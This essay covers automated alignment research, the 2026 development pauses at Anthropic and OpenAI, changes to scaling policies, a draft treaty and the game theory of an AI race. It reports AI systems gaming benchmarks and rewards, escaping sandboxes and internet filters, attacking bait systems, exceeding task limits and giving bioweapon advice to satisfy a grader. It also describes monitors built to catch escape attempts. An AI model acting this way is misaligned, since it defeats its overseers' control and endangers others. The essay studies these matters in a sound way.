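In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, use it to train a small model for about half an hour, and see the score before trying again.

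Chen and colleagues measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed. They averaged the shares over three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

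For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and all had written about at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours.

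The comparison favoured the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as a fair contest. The humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and only the best one counted. More attempts tend to produce a higher top score by luck alone. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it really was. The comparison does show that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour per agent, once people have decided what to measure.

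In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Carlsmith hopes that weaker AIs can help align stronger ones in this way. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

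Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model and hoping for a luckier score. They worry more about failures that no benchmark measures, because agents then have no score to improve. They also worry that alignment may advance more slowly than capability, since serious failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, while feedback on capability is quick.

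In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss tasks that people can't easily check. Chen and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that an automated researcher can be dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgement lets its errors through.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on research that had no score to optimize. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when data have changed. They gave each question to an agent, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

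The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired broken servers, ran hundreds of experiments and came up with initial ideas much like the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and finished with more than half the budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

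Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the work. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model doesn't explain them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the result could soon be out of date.

The same model therefore did well when its work was scored on benchmarks but badly when it had to decide for itself what was worth finding out. If solving alignment mostly means fixing known failures, automated researchers could already help. There is less evidence that they can help develop any new concepts it still needs, which is work Soares counts as serial.

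### What if safety gets 5 per cent?

Even good automated researchers achieve little for alignment if developers assign them to other work. In one much-discussed scenario, a company always spends 5 per cent of its resources on reducing the risk of an AI takeover, not counting safety work that is commercially worthwhile anyway, such as stopping a model from cheating in training. Eventually the company has AI good enough to do all the safety research. The scenario's author guesses that things go well if those systems can do the equivalent of 20 years of sequential research before capabilities rise much further.

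A critic answers that if alignment is at least as hard as capabilities, and most of the effort goes into capabilities, the company will get a capable, misaligned system. For example, if each needs 100 units of work, and the company does 95 units a year on capabilities and 5 on alignment, capabilities take just over a year and alignment takes 20 years.

That calculation assumes that doubling the effort doubles the progress. The scenario's author suspects that capabilities research depends more on computing power, so extra researchers would add less to it. If progress in both fields grew with the square root of effort, capabilities would advance about 4.4 times as fast as alignment, not 19 times. The critic replies that this difference between the fields would have to be several orders of magnitude to make up for alignment's small budget and greater difficulty. The budget accounts for only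 a factor of 19, and the rest depends on how much harder alignment is, which, as Ngo says, nobody knows.

The critic's deeper objection, held with about 70 per cent confidence, is that any AI able to solve alignment could also outwit humanity, so it would have to be aligned before anyone could trust it with the job. On this view, a system can't be usefully "20 per cent aligned", because it would still gain by taking over. If so, spending a bigger safety budget on automated researchers wouldn't help. But this assumes that alignment is a single task that one mind solves. Sonnet 5 was nowhere near able to defeat humanity and still improved its successor, though on failures that people had already defined.

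How much safety research gets done also depends on who has the best models. For this reason, a reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that automation might be better sooner than later. If three companies had leading models and one cared mainly about safety, about a third of automated research might go to alignment. If five more companies caught up, the share might fall to an eighth. This assumes that a company concerned about safety spends all its automated research on alignment, and the 5 per cent scenario is a more cautious guess.

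The critic could understand a plan to build an AI capable of automating research and then devote 95 per cent of the AI's effort to safety. With the earlier figures, alignment would take just over a year and the next rise in capabilities would take 20 years. The company would be practising what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, and it would need its competitors to do the same.

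## What developers and governments have done about the order

Carlsmith's plan works only if developers stop when the next system would be too dangerous to build. Anthropic promised in 2023 to do something like this, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. Their record is the best evidence so far on whether anyone can delay capabilities until alignment is solved.

### Promises made in advance

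In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a programme to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company gave the programme four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but did not promise to hold capabilities back in the meantime. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products.

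Anthropic made a promise about the order in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set capability thresholds and required stricter safeguards for any model that crossed one. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The pledge didn't require Anthropic to solve alignment first, because a model with bad goals could have met the standard if the company could contain it well enough.

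Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Second, politicians had become more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards that later models would need may be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND says that the strictest security standard it defines is not currently possible.

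Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

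| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All its close competitors can make such an argument | Delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| One competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost | Try to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No commitment to delay |

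The last row follows from the other three and describes the situation that people worried about a race expect. The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the list doesn't cover, which leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement at the time.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was abandoning its experiment in restricting itself, though he accepted that it had technically reserved the right to do so. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that this right came from a footnote in the second version of the policy, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The pledge had therefore always been conditional, but Anthropic let people believe it was binding.

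Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and used the footnote, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger, even when they added a lot. Under the old thresholds, it also had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. But they think a pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious, and that a published report admitting unacceptable risk won't get the same reaction. They add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

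To meet its pledge, Anthropic developed filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says the burden was reasonable. It dropped the pledge before reaching the next set of safeguards, which might have required a long pause. Promises of this kind seem able to lead developers to adopt manageable safeguards sooner, but this one was never shown to be strong enough to delay work on capabilities.

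### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had held back some work before the July incidents. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in *environments*, which are tasks whose results can be scored. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. It had also accidentally trained on some models' written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It found problems in more than a tenth of them and restored those only after fixing them.

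OpenAI paused some of its work on models because of the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its most advanced models on research computers immediately after the attack, wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking ability.

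Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In response, the company paused outside groups' hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped training in its higher-risk environments.

| Work held back | Length | What allowed it to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | About a month from April | A new review of every repaired environment |
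| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation from the internet and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | Rules for testers, such as checking that a task can be solved |
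| Anthropic: training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | A monitor for attempts to escape, or a check by hand |

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards.

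These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible. OpenAI says the work caused great cost and delay, and that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But Anthropic was also holding back some of its training that summer, so OpenAI's rival was not continuing unrestricted. The pauses also lasted only weeks, and developers would need 78 two-week pauses to make up the time in the earlier example where alignment research finishes three years too late.

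### Were they waiting for a solution?

Most of the conditions for resuming were repairs, such as better-sealed test environments, monitors and corrected tasks. OpenAI came closest to waiting for alignment, because before restarting the largest run it also wanted more evidence that its models would behave well.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one experiment in which researchers took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack and added security systems as bait, which a model could attack instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked the bait in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

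That is a large improvement on a known failure, but it isn't strong evidence about unseen failures, and it doesn't rule out a low rate of the known one. A model that took the bait 1 per cent of the time would have about a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 independent tests. Astra might also have recognised the test, since it was based on a famous incident.

An experiment by Anthropic illustrates how repairs and solutions can overlap. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Repairing training environments therefore seems to remove one cause of misalignment,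 which making the test environment more secure would not do.

Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause. In September, it said its checks before release had given it no warning of misalignment this severe, and called the subject "unsettled science". It had already resumed most of the paused training by then. The company was willing to continue training with a problem it said it had not solved, as long as it had fixed the faults it knew about.

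Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests. This decision came closer to making a capable system wait for alignment, but OpenAI had already built the model, and a system able to take control might do so before release.

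### Proposals to slow every developer

Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, and pacing across the field, which requires governments and competitors to cooperate. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which called for more coordination across the field. The company itself wants the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable and effective way to coordinate the pace as soon as possible.

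In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI. That step would help outsiders see what the companies are doing, but it would not by itself slow them down.

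OpenAI has called for *safety cases* before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one would put safety before capability at each stage, much as Carlsmith's safety range does. The length of the delay would depend on who judges the argument, because a company that judges its own safety case can resume training whenever it is satisfied, while an independent regulator could make it wait.

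A public statement from October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. The first condition comes close to requiring that researchers solve alignment first. Under the second, the public could refuse even a system that every expert considered safe.

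### What a treaty would have to forbid

A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from MIRI's technical governance team described how such a ban could work. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presents a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which might take decades.

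The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ *floating-point operations* (FLOP), a measure of the calculations needed to train a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Developers could keep using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but they could not train another model on that scale.

Inspectors would also have to know where the chips are. The treaty prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip manages 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the two limits after

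10²² / (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

10²⁴ / (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 125 million seconds, or about four years

A small secret cluster could therefore pass the lower limit fairly quickly but would take years to reach the upper one.

A limit on calculations gets weaker as better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This restriction faces Ngo's objection that nobody can cleanly separate alignment research from capabilities research. Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce a restriction on research they would also have to judge whether a new training method was meant to make models safer or stronger.

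Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of secret information and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They also say that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. They think the treaty is worth pursuing anyway, because even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far more risk than governments tolerate from nuclear power.

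They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years.

### Would a competitor hold back too?

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, uses the term *burning a lead* for a developer ahead of the others spending its advantage on safety. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is an example. A developer can also *drop out of the race* and accept that it will fall behind. It can do either without anyone else's agreement. But burning a lead provides only as much time as the lead lasts, and dropping out does not remove the danger from other developers.

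Carlsmith thinks the situation between countries may be easier than the *prisoner's dilemma* people often assume. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody raced. In his example, a country faces a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its competitor does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

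To compare the choices, suppose the country values a surviving world at 100 if it leads, 80 if the two share it and 60 if its competitor leads, and values extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

| | Competitor holds back | Competitor rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 72 | 24 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 37 |

The country does best by matching its competitor, whether that means rushing or holding back. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the competitor will also hold back is above 37 per cent. Even imperfect inspections could give a country that much confidence.

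The game changes if the country thinks the danger is small. With risks a tenth as large, at 5, 6 and 1 per cent, it scores 95 by rushing and 79 by holding back if its competitor holds back. If its competitor rushes, the scores are 76 and 56. It should rush either way, but if both countries do, each gets 76 instead of the 79 it would get if both held back. Carlsmith also points out that one government that doesn't believe in the danger can spoil the agreement for everyone. Evidence about alignment matters for diplomacy as well as engineering because it affects whether governments want an agreement.

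He also lists ways restraint could do harm. Whoever controlled an international body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might abuse that power. A badly planned pause could cause a backlash without making anyone safer, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. An overhang of unused potential could build up during the pause. A complete shutdown might stop the alignment research that the pause was meant to allow.

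Carlsmith concludes that governments should make sure they can slow AI down, and should be ready to decide against a particular pause if its downsides are too great. He objects to giving up technical safety work to campaign for restraint. This seems right for anyone unsure how hard alignment is, since a pause achieves little if nobody uses it to make progress on safety.

### The case for racing

Many supporters of rapid development think that if the United States slows down, China will build advanced AI first. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI. President Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants measures that speed up American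 innovation and slow the country's rivals.

Trump and Zuckerberg have both resisted a general slowdown. Trump said in September 2026 that a smart president was all it took to rein in AI. The Indian news outlet ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied companies didn't need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns. His example suggests a serious alternative to a treaty, in which each company delays when it sees a problem. This works for problems that a company can see and has a reason to fix, but less well when most of the harm would fall on other people.

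The competition argument holds even if countries take the risk of extinction into account. In Carlsmith's example, a country that expects its competitor to rush is right to rush too. If it fears the competitor's rule enough, it may be right to rush even when the competitor holds back. Suppose it values a world led by its competitor at 10 instead of 60, and a shared world at 55 instead of 80. Rushing alone is then worth 50, compared with 49.5 for holding back together. Supporters can add that a pause would delay medicines and economic growth, the benefits set against the danger in the models of timing.

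Rendall and colleagues reply that a race has three dangers. The United States might lose it. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might start a war to prevent it. And both countries might lose control of what they build, in which case it wouldn't matter who had won. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American decision to race could prompt China to start racing too.

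The weakest part of the argument for racing is the assumption that the winner will control the system. Finishing first could matter a great deal if alignment is nearly solved, but it gains a country nothing if nobody can align a superintelligence. The arguments for racing and for pausing therefore both depend on how hard alignment is.

### What governments have agreed so far

Laws in California, New York and the European Union have started to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own helped shape these laws. Publication makes it easier to notice when a company breaks its commitments, but a company can accurately describe a danger and still keep developing the system.

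Carlsmith thinks each country should go much further and make it illegal to proceed with AI that might kill everyone unless a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. The evidence should be at least as detailed as what regulators demand for nuclear power or commercial flight. He is more hopeful about national rules like these than about international ones, because national governments already have the power to enforce them.

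The US government has so far chosen a voluntary arrangement that nobody can enforce in court. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Such a channel could help each side find out what the other is doing, which matters in a stag hunt, but it provides far less verification than inspectors counting chips would.
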